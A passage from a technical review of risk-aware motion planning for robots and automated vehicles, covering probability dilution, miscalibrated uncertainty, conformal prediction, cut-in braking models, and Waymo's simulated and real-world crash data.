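| 10 m | 7.6% |
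| 30 m | 2.6% |

As uncertainty about the obstacle's position grows, the calculated probability of collision first rises. Beyond about 3 metres of uncertainty it falls, because the probability curve spreads so widely that most of it lies far to either side of the danger zone. A planner with a 5% limit would therefore reject the path at 3 or 10 metres of uncertainty but accept it at 30, when the obstacle's position is least certain.

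On a flat surface the effect is stronger, because the probability spreads in two directions. For an obstacle whose best estimate is exactly on the path, the probability at a given moment is

P = 1 − exp(−R² / (2σ²))

where R is the distance at which the two touch. For a robot and a person who touch when their centres are 0.8 metres apart, P falls below 5% once σ exceeds 2.5 metres. Past that point, a 5% limit allows the robot to plan a path straight through the place where the person is most likely to be.

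Aerospace engineers were the first to study this problem, in close passes between satellites or between a satellite and debris. They had known about it for some 15 years when Balch, Martin and Ferson explained why it misleads in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017; published in the Proceedings of the Royal Society A in 2019). Errors in predicted satellite positions are usually hundreds of metres, while satellites measure a few metres. If σ, the standard deviation of the position error, is ten times R, the combined radius of the two objects, the formula for collision probability cannot give more than 0.5%. An analyst will then always be at least 99.5% confident of a miss, even when the satellites are about to collide.

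Lowering the alarm threshold helps only up to a point. NASA's CARA team treated any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions when the error σ is ten times the combined radius R. The missed 9% is roughly the threshold divided by the largest probability the formula can give, 0.044% / 0.5%. The threshold catches 65% when σ is 20 times R, and none when σ is more than about 34 times R. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, no alarm is possible until the error drops below about 170 metres.

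They trace the fault to a basic rule of probability, that the chances of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to 1. Poor data justify little belief in either, but lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other. They also prove that for any ordinary probability distribution over a fixed but unknown quantity, there is some false statement to which it will almost certainly assign a high probability. Whether that statement matters in practice has to be checked case by case. It does in satellite tracking, where the false statement is that two objects will miss each other.

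The diluted probability can still be correct on average. If obstacles are spread evenly over a wide area and the sensor is very poor, only about 2.6% of those measured at 3 metres will really be within 1 metre, as forecast. Balch and colleagues instead ask how likely an alarm is when a collision is coming. An operator who cannot improve the data might reasonably act on the average. A robot can usually improve its data by slowing down and looking again, but the low probability gives it no reason to.

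Dilution is also legitimate when the movement itself is random. If a tumbling satellite on a collision course fires its thruster in an unknown direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely. A person's movement over the next four seconds is partly random in this way, but a robot's error about its own position is not.

Balch and colleagues' remedy is to draw a region around each object that contains its true position with a chosen probability, and to act whenever the regions overlap. In the example, a region of two standard deviations just reaches the danger zone when σ is 1 metre and covers it at 3, 10 and 30 metres, so more uncertainty never makes the situation look safer. The drawback is that the planner may freeze. REFINE, which used such regions in the earlier motorway comparison, never crashed but often stopped.

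### Wrong uncertainties in a simulated corridor

Serfling and colleagues set out to produce all these failures. Their planner, an extension of Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI, drove a simulated robot 36 metres along a featureless corridor 6 metres wide. They tested three crowd densities, with at least 100 runs per setting. The pedestrians treated the robot like any other object.

They distorted the robot's uncertainty about where people would go and about its own position. To understate or overstate the uncertainty about its position, they changed the noise settings of its positioning software. To overstate the uncertainty about people, they started with a larger variance and multiplied it by 1.2 at each step of the forecast. Over 40 steps, or 2 seconds, the multiplication alone would widen the standard deviation from 0.22 to 8.6 metres. It would pass 2.5 metres about 1.3 seconds ahead, so for the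 rest of the forecast a 5% limit could not rule out a path through a person straight ahead.

The results for the densest crowd were as follows. The predicted risk is the collision probability for the next time step, 0.05 seconds ahead.

| Uncertainty about people | Uncertainty about the robot | Reached the goal | Average speed | Predicted risk | Time steps in collision | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
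| Understated | Understated | 87.7% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.8% | 1.04 |
| Understated | Overstated | 47.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.3% | 1.16 |
| Overstated | Understated | 95.4% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.1% | 0.13 |
| Overstated | Overstated | 67.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.8% | 0.20 |

When the planner's uncertainty about people was understated, collisions were more than 50 times as frequent as predicted. The planner's log loss was over 1, compared with about 0.2 for always predicting the average collision frequency. Because collisions occurred in only 5% of steps, a log loss that high means the typical probability the planner gave to those collisions was below one in a billion.

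Overstating only the uncertainty about people made the robot drive cautiously. In the crowd of medium density, it took 63 seconds instead of about 45, and nearly 99% of runs reached the goal. In the sparsest crowd, it took 58 seconds instead of 43, and success and collision rates did not improve.

Overstating both uncertainties, rather than only the uncertainty about people, cut success from 95.4% to 67.3%. Predicted risk fell from 1.59% to 0.76%, and the robot drove faster. The risk predictions had a log loss of 0.20, about the same as a constant guess. Serfling and colleagues attribute these results to probability dilution. The same change also reduced success in the other two crowds, though by less.

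The pattern fits dilution, but the test does not isolate it. In the 95.4% setting, the uncertainty about the robot's position was understated, so the test compares understated with overstated uncertainty. With the software's default settings, 78% of runs reached the goal. Changing the noise settings can worsen the position estimate as well as its stated uncertainty, and a robot that loses its place in a featureless corridor may miss the goal for reasons unrelated to collision probability. Overstating the uncertainty about the robot's position reduced success just as sharply when the forecasts of people were too narrow.

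The role of the risk threshold is also unclear, because the paper's two definitions of it (equations 4 and 16) conflict. Under the second, the planner rejects almost nothing, so Serfling and colleagues' explanation that diluted probabilities fell below the threshold cannot be right. Dilution could still have affected the planner through its cost function, which includes a penalty proportional to predicted risk.

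Some of the apparent miscalibration arises because the planner and the test use different collision areas. The planner computes the chance of a person being inside a square that extends 0.4 metres from the robot's centre in each direction, but the test counts a collision whenever the two are within 0.8 metres of each other. The square has about a third of the area of a circle with that radius, so even a perfect forecast would have predicted only about a third of the collisions if people were evenly spread around the robot. This could account for most of the gap between 1.59% and 4.1%, but not for a factor of 50.

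The averages for speed, collisions and risk include only runs that reached the goal. This excludes a third of the runs in the last row of the table, probably the worst ones, but only a twentieth in the row above. A run could also include collisions and still count as reaching the goal. The experiment is good evidence that inflating every uncertainty is not a safe default, but weaker evidence of how much dilution would affect a real robot.

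### Recalibration and conformal prediction

The direct way to fix a wrong uncertainty estimate is to measure the errors and adjust the estimate to match. If past errors average twice the predicted standard deviation, the planner can double it. Serfling and colleagues propose making such corrections while the robot is running, with methods such as conformal prediction.

Conformal prediction estimates a predictor's uncertainty from its past errors instead of relying on the predictor's own estimate. Suppose engineers have 99 forecasts of a pedestrian's position 2 seconds ahead, along with the actual positions. They sort the errors by size and take the 95th smallest, say 1.2 metres. A circle of that radius around the next forecast will contain the pedestrian with at least 95% probability. The errors need not follow a bell curve, and the predictor can be an opaque neural network. A planner that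 keeps out of the circle also avoids dilution, because worse forecasts make the circle bigger.

The guarantee holds only if the next case resembles the recorded ones, so a guarantee based on errors from dry afternoons does not extend to an icy morning. The robot's own behavior can also break this condition, because people respond to the robot and a new planner may lead it into situations the old one avoided.

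The 95% is also an average over all cases. If one pedestrian in 20 runs, the circle could contain 97% of the walkers and only 57% of the runners and still meet the guarantee. Separate circles for runners and walkers would fix this only if the software can tell in advance who is about to run.

The guarantee covers one forecast at a time, so the collision probability of a whole plan can be far higher, as it can with a limit on each time step. Stricter guarantees need much more data. A circle with a 99.9999% guarantee requires at least 999,999 recorded errors, and its radius would depend on the largest of them. In a crowd, circles that wide would leave the robot nowhere to go.

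Versions that adjust while running enlarge the circle after each miss and shrink it after each success. They can keep the long-run share of misses near 5% even when conditions change. At ten forecasts a second, 5% is still 1,800 misses an hour. The misses tend to cluster when people suddenly change their behavior, such as when a school lets out, before the circle has had time to grow.

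## Evidence on whether planning for risk prevents more collisions

A planner with all of these weaknesses could still prevent more crashes than a system that only reacts. Few researchers have tested this directly by running the same vehicle with and without risk-aware planning and counting the collisions. Most of the evidence comes from comparisons of simple driver models, simulated replays of real crashes and the crash records of driverless taxis.

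### What a fair test needs

A comparison should test the risk-aware and reactive planners on the same scenarios, and the reactive planner should be good, because simple methods can be hard to beat. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), a textbook planner scored 90.0 out of 100 on a standard set of nuPlan scenarios, 2.8 points behind PDM-Closed, a leading rule-based planner. PDM-Closed has the advantage of choosing trajectories with a copy of the benchmark's scoring formula. A risk-aware planner that beats a weak reactive planner by a wide margin may therefore be no better than a textbook one.

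In a test of a planner, other road users should respond to the car. The weakest test design, called open-loop, does not move the car at all. *RiskWorld* (2026), a risk-aware planner, has open-loop results from 5,119 recorded moments. These measure how far its planned paths, up to 3 seconds long, are from the human driver's path and how often they overlap other road users. A plan that slows down early counts as an error if the human did not slow down.

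In a closed-loop test, the simulated car carries out its plans. *Plan-R1* (2025) explains that the other cars in nuPlan either repeat their recorded movements or follow the intelligent driver model (IDM), a formula that adjusts their speed to the vehicle ahead. Repeated movements can make a cautious planner score worse, because a recorded driver behind will run into a car that slows down. They can also make it score better, because a pedestrian who steps out at a fixed time will have crossed before a late car arrives, even if that car was driven badly.

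*OnCue* (2026) runs tests with hidden road users in two ways, with their movement either following a timetable or being triggered. For a variant of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) that accounts for hidden areas, switching from timed to triggered movement added no collisions in 59 pedestrian tests and four in 140 cyclist tests.

A test also has to measure delay, because a planner that drives slowly everywhere will look safe. On the example street, slowing from 30 to 20 km/h beside the van cut the expected impact energy by 70% without any estimate of risk. Suppose a planner picks 30 of every 100 parked vans and slows to 20 km/h beside each, which adds 36 seconds in all. A car with no risk estimate could add the same delay by passing all 100 vans at 26 km/h, which would cut the expected impact energy by 34%. The planner does better only if its 30 vans account for at least about half of the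 danger. If it picked them at random, they would account for 30% of the danger, and the cut would be 21%.

Combined scores can hide a planner's lack of progress. According to *CaRL* (2025), nuPlan weights progress along the route, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2, then applies penalties for serious failures. Before penalties, a planner that earns 30% of the marks for progress and full marks for everything else scores 78%, while one that fails only on time to collision scores 69%. *nuPlan-R* (2025) adds a success rate that treats extremely low progress as a failure, but this doesn't catch planners that are slow without being nearly stationary.

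The measured benefit also depends on whether a study reports total collisions or collisions per kilometre. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes software that corrects the plans of a driving network before the car follows them. On 220 simulated routes, the software reduced collisions from 117 to 97, or 17%. Collisions per kilometre fell more, by 31%, because the car also got further along its routes.

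### Early and late braking for cut-ins

Work on UN Regulation 157 produced a direct comparison of early and late action. The regulation, adopted in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without constant supervision. These systems must avoid crashes that a competent and careful human driver could avoid, so regulators needed a computer model of that driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) compared four models. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, where Mattas and most of the team worked, devised one of them.

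Two of the models only react. The regulation's formula treats a cut-in as avoidable if, once the other car is 0.3 metres over the line,

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres a second, 6 is the braking deceleration in m/s² and 0.35 is the delay in seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres a second, the limit is 1.2 seconds. The second reactive model, called the competent and careful driver, waits until the other car has moved further sideways than drivers normally wander within a lane. It then takes 0.75 seconds to react and brakes at up to 7.6 m/s², but only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

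The other two models anticipate. One follows the rules of responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) and brakes hard as soon as both the sideways and the forward gap are too small. The other, the Joint Research Centre's fuzzy safety model (FSM), uses the other car's sideways speed to predict whether it will end up in the ego vehicle's path. It then rates the danger on two scales from 0 to 1, a proactive one (PFS) and a critical one (CFS), and brakes at

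3 × PFS if CFS is 0, and 3 + 3 × CFS otherwise

in m/s². A proactive rating of 0.5 with no critical danger leads to braking at 1.5 m/s², about as hard as for a traffic light.

Mattas and colleagues took the 99 most dangerous cut-ins from highD, a set of recordings of German motorway traffic. The human drivers had avoided a collision in all of them. In the simulation, the ego vehicle kept a constant speed until the model braked. To count false alarms, they also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of vehicles in neighbouring lanes that never changed lanes.

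| Model | Collisions in 99 cut-ins | Needless braking in 243,897 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation's formula | 14 | 0 |
| Competent and careful driver | 9 | 3 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |
| FSM | 0 | 15,782 |

The fuzzy model had no collisions, although its hardest braking was 6 m/s², less than the 7.6 m/s² available to the competent and careful driver model. In the cases where the reactive models crashed, the real drivers never braked harder than 3 m/s² because they had seen the cut-in coming and eased off.

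The fuzzy model also braked needlessly beside 6.5% of the vehicles that stayed in their lanes, compared with 0.3% for RSS. However, RSS braked hard each time, while the fuzzy model mostly braked gently and braked hard less often than the real drivers did. This fits the earlier argument that a system can act on weak evidence if it can respond mildly.

Early braking did not always help. In some simulated cut-ins, the other car drifted across so slowly that it would have passed behind the ego vehicle, but RSS braked anyway and caused a collision. When the car ahead changed lane and revealed a stationary vehicle, anticipation gave no advantage, because none of the models could detect the obstacle beforehand. A planner that kept a longer gap behind vehicles that blocked its view might have done better, but the models had no such rule.

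Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested the competent and careful driver model and the fuzzy model on more dangerous events. They reconstructed 38 cut-ins from American recordings in which the driver had narrowly avoided a crash, then replaced the driver's braking with each model's response. With no response, 24 of the cut-ins would have ended in a collision.

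The competent and careful driver model crashed in three events, and where it braked, it did so a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human. The fuzzy model never crashed and braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the human, but it once braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues concluded that the competent and careful driver model is not competent enough to serve as a benchmark and that the fuzzy model seems overly careful.

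Three crashes against none is a small difference. If the models were equally good, one of them would have all three crashes a quarter of the time. The recordings also leave out many drivers who anticipated well, because near-crashes were identified mainly by hard braking or swerving. In both studies, the other car followed its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle did.

The results are good evidence for acting early on a predicted movement. They are weaker evidence for planning with probabilities, because neither RSS nor the fuzzy model calculates a collision probability.

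### Fatal crashes replayed with an automated driver

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017, and could reconstruct and simulate 72 of them. They replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations. They timed the car's approach so that it would have met the other party if it had carried on normally, because otherwise a slower car could avoid the crash merely by arriving late. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

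In the 52 simulations where the software replaced the driver who had caused the crash, it avoided every collision. It mostly did so by following basic rules, such as stopping at red lights and staying in its lane, which does not require estimating risk.

In the other 39, it replaced a driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake. It avoided 32 collisions, made four less severe and could do nothing about the other three, in which another vehicle hit it from behind. In one of the four less severe crashes, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%.

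In 20 of the 32 avoided collisions, the software made no urgent manoeuvre, defined in the study as braking harder than 0.5 g (4.9 m/s²) or turning faster than 8.3 degrees a second. In 2022, Scanlon and colleagues used the other 12 and the four milder crashes, 16 conflicts in all, to compare the software with NIEON, the simulated attentive human. The 39 cases are divided between the two studies.

| Outcome with Waymo's software responding | Cases |
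|---|---|
| Avoided without an urgent manoeuvre | 20 |
| Avoided with an urgent manoeuvre, as NIEON also would have | 10 |
| Avoided with an urgent manoeuvre, where NIEON would have crashed | 2 |
| Less severe crash | 4 |
| Hit from behind, unchanged | 3 |

Early adjustment prevented 20 of these crashes, ten times as many as reacting better than an attentive human did. But risk-aware planning does not deserve credit for all 20. The study sorted the cases by how hard the car braked or turned, not by why. A car that sees a pedestrian early and brakes at 0.4 g counts as having avoided the conflict, although a reactive system with good sensors could do the same. Keeping to the speed limit could also be enough to prevent a crash. Police reported that many of the original drivers were impaired, so a sober driver might have avoided some of the 20. NIEON cannot show how many, because it starts from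 the software's own approach.

The simulations mostly left out other traffic, which police records seldom describe, so they contained few hazards like the parked van, where planning for an unseen person should matter most. They assumed average sensor performance and used a single reconstruction of nearly every crash. They also included only crashes that human drivers had, so they could not show what new ones an automated car might cause, for example by slowing when the driver behind does not expect it.

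### Crash records of driverless taxis

Data from real crashes avoid the problems of simulation. Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. It had about 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%. Both comparisons count crashes regardless of fault.

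| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into another's rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and adjusts the injury figures for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and cover only surface streets. Waymo also pools results from all its software versions, and its cars have not driven far enough for a separate comparison of deaths.

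Analysts have also pointed out that Waymo's cars are limited to urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Waymo produces the figures itself, though it publishes the underlying data for others to check. An outside study by the IIHS broadly supports them. It found in July 2026 that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, according to *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026). Waymo's cars ran into other vehicles from behind 91% less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. If a cautious planner were provoking many crashes by braking needlessly, Waymo's cars should have been hit from behind more often than human drivers.

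Some failures don't show up in crash rates. Turnbull also mentions reports of Waymo cars driving past stopped school buses, into an active crime scene and into floodwater.

The records are strong evidence that the whole system has fewer injury crashes than the human drivers around it. They cannot show how much of the reduction comes from the planner, because the system differs from human drivers in many other ways. Its sensors cover all directions, it is never drunk or distracted by a phone, it reacts faster, it is designed to obey the speed limit, the company chooses where it operates, and a separate layer checks its trajectories.

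If sober, law-abiding driving halved the injury crash rate, and better sensing and reactions removed 64% of the remaining crashes, the total reduction would be 82% even if risk-aware planning contributed nothing. If those two effects were only 30% and 40%, planning would have to remove 57% of the remaining crashes to reach the same total. The fleet figures are equally consistent with both cases.

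Results by crash type offer only hints. The largest reductions were at junctions and in single-vehicle crashes, where obeying signals and staying in lane should help most. Pedestrian injury crashes fell by 93%, far more than the 8.5% reduction PARTS found for emergency braking in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists combined, so ordinary late braking can't explain the fall. Better sensors and lower speeds could explain some of it, however. A crash like the one in Santa Monica adds one minor injury to the total whether or not the car approached too fast.

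Newer human-driven cars are more likely to have emergency braking, so comparing Waymo's cars with them removes one difference. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer safety equipment therefore accounts for little of the gap, but other differences between Waymo's cars and human-driven cars remain. Waymo could isolate the planner's effect by replaying the same conflicts with the forecasts of hidden or undecided road users switched off, but none of its studies described here does this.

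### Taking the risk term out

In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one part of a system and measure the change. Ablations are common in planning research, but few from 2025 or 2026 remove only the risk term and report both collisions and delay.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* comes closest to testing whether planning for risk prevents more collisions. The full method includes a soft penalty for getting close to other road users and a hard test that rejects plans in which the car's outline would overlap another's. Removing only the hard test on 36 routes raised collisions from 10 to 17 and changed the distance driven by less than 0.2%, so the full method did not avoid collisions by driving less. The numbers are small, though, and two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. The hard test also checks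 for overlap without estimating a probability, so the experiment measures only the effect of adding a hard constraint to a soft penalty, which is one part of risk-aware planning.

*OnCue* tested a version of IDM that allows for hidden areas, both with its view blocked and with a clear view. In the pedestrian tests, it collided 1.7% of the time with its view blocked and 5.1% with a clear view. For cyclists, the figures were 7.1% and 18.5%. The planner probably did worse with a clear view because it slows down for hidden areas and had none to slow down for. This suggests that caution about hidden areas can prevent more collisions than extra information does, at least for a simple planner that responds late to people it can see. We would need to compare delays to tell whether any equally slow car would have done as well.

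The ordinary version of IDM hit the pedestrian in all 16 tests when it had half a second to respond. For hidden vehicles, it collided in 60% of tests with half a second and 70% with one second, though those groups contained only five and ten tests. With at least 1.5 seconds, it collided in no more than 20% of tests.

Other ablations also suggest that planning for risk helps, but their evidence is weaker. In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, a version of the planner that ignored the risk from hidden areas did worst on every measure, including a minimum time to collision of 3.59 seconds. This measures how close the vehicle came to a collision, and 3.59 seconds would not trigger most emergency braking systems. In *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), a learned planner collided in 6.0% of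 its last 200 training episodes. Removing a constraint based on where other vehicles could reach raised this by 3.5%, presumably percentage points, which would be seven more episodes. Results from training may not carry over to new situations.

*CoFreeVLA* (2026) adds safety layers one at a time to robots with two arms, with 150 trials for each version. The first version has only a gate that blocks risky movements, much like an emergency layer. It reduced collisions but left the arms stuck after a block. Adding a recovery step reduced collisions further and let more tasks finish, and training the robot to propose less risky movements brought another gain. This order is well suited to testing what planning adds to a reactive layer, but avoiding a collision between two arms on a table is a different problem from judging whether somebody is behind a van.

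A planner's risk term may have little effect on its choices. *SAFER* (2026) breaks down several decisions by a planner that penalises predicted collision probability. In its examples of normal driving, none of the 270 candidate plans came near a collision, so the penalty made no difference to the choice. In three decisions where the penalty did matter, it accounted for 21%, 6% and 54% of the chosen plan's advantage over the plan the network had first suggested. An average over many uneventful miles could therefore hide a real benefit in the few situations where the risk term matters.

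The quality of the forecast can also determine whether uncertainty-aware planning helps or hurts. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) tested one type of uncertainty-aware planner with two predictors, among simulated road users who reacted to the car. With an 8-second horizon, the planner scored 0.79 with one predictor and 0.55 with the other, while a simpler baseline scored 0.72. The predictor that gave the higher score had larger position errors but a lower log loss, meaning that its stated uncertainty matched its errors better. The margins of error for 0.79 and 0.72 overlap, so the gain over the baseline is uncertain, but the loss with the other predictor is clear.
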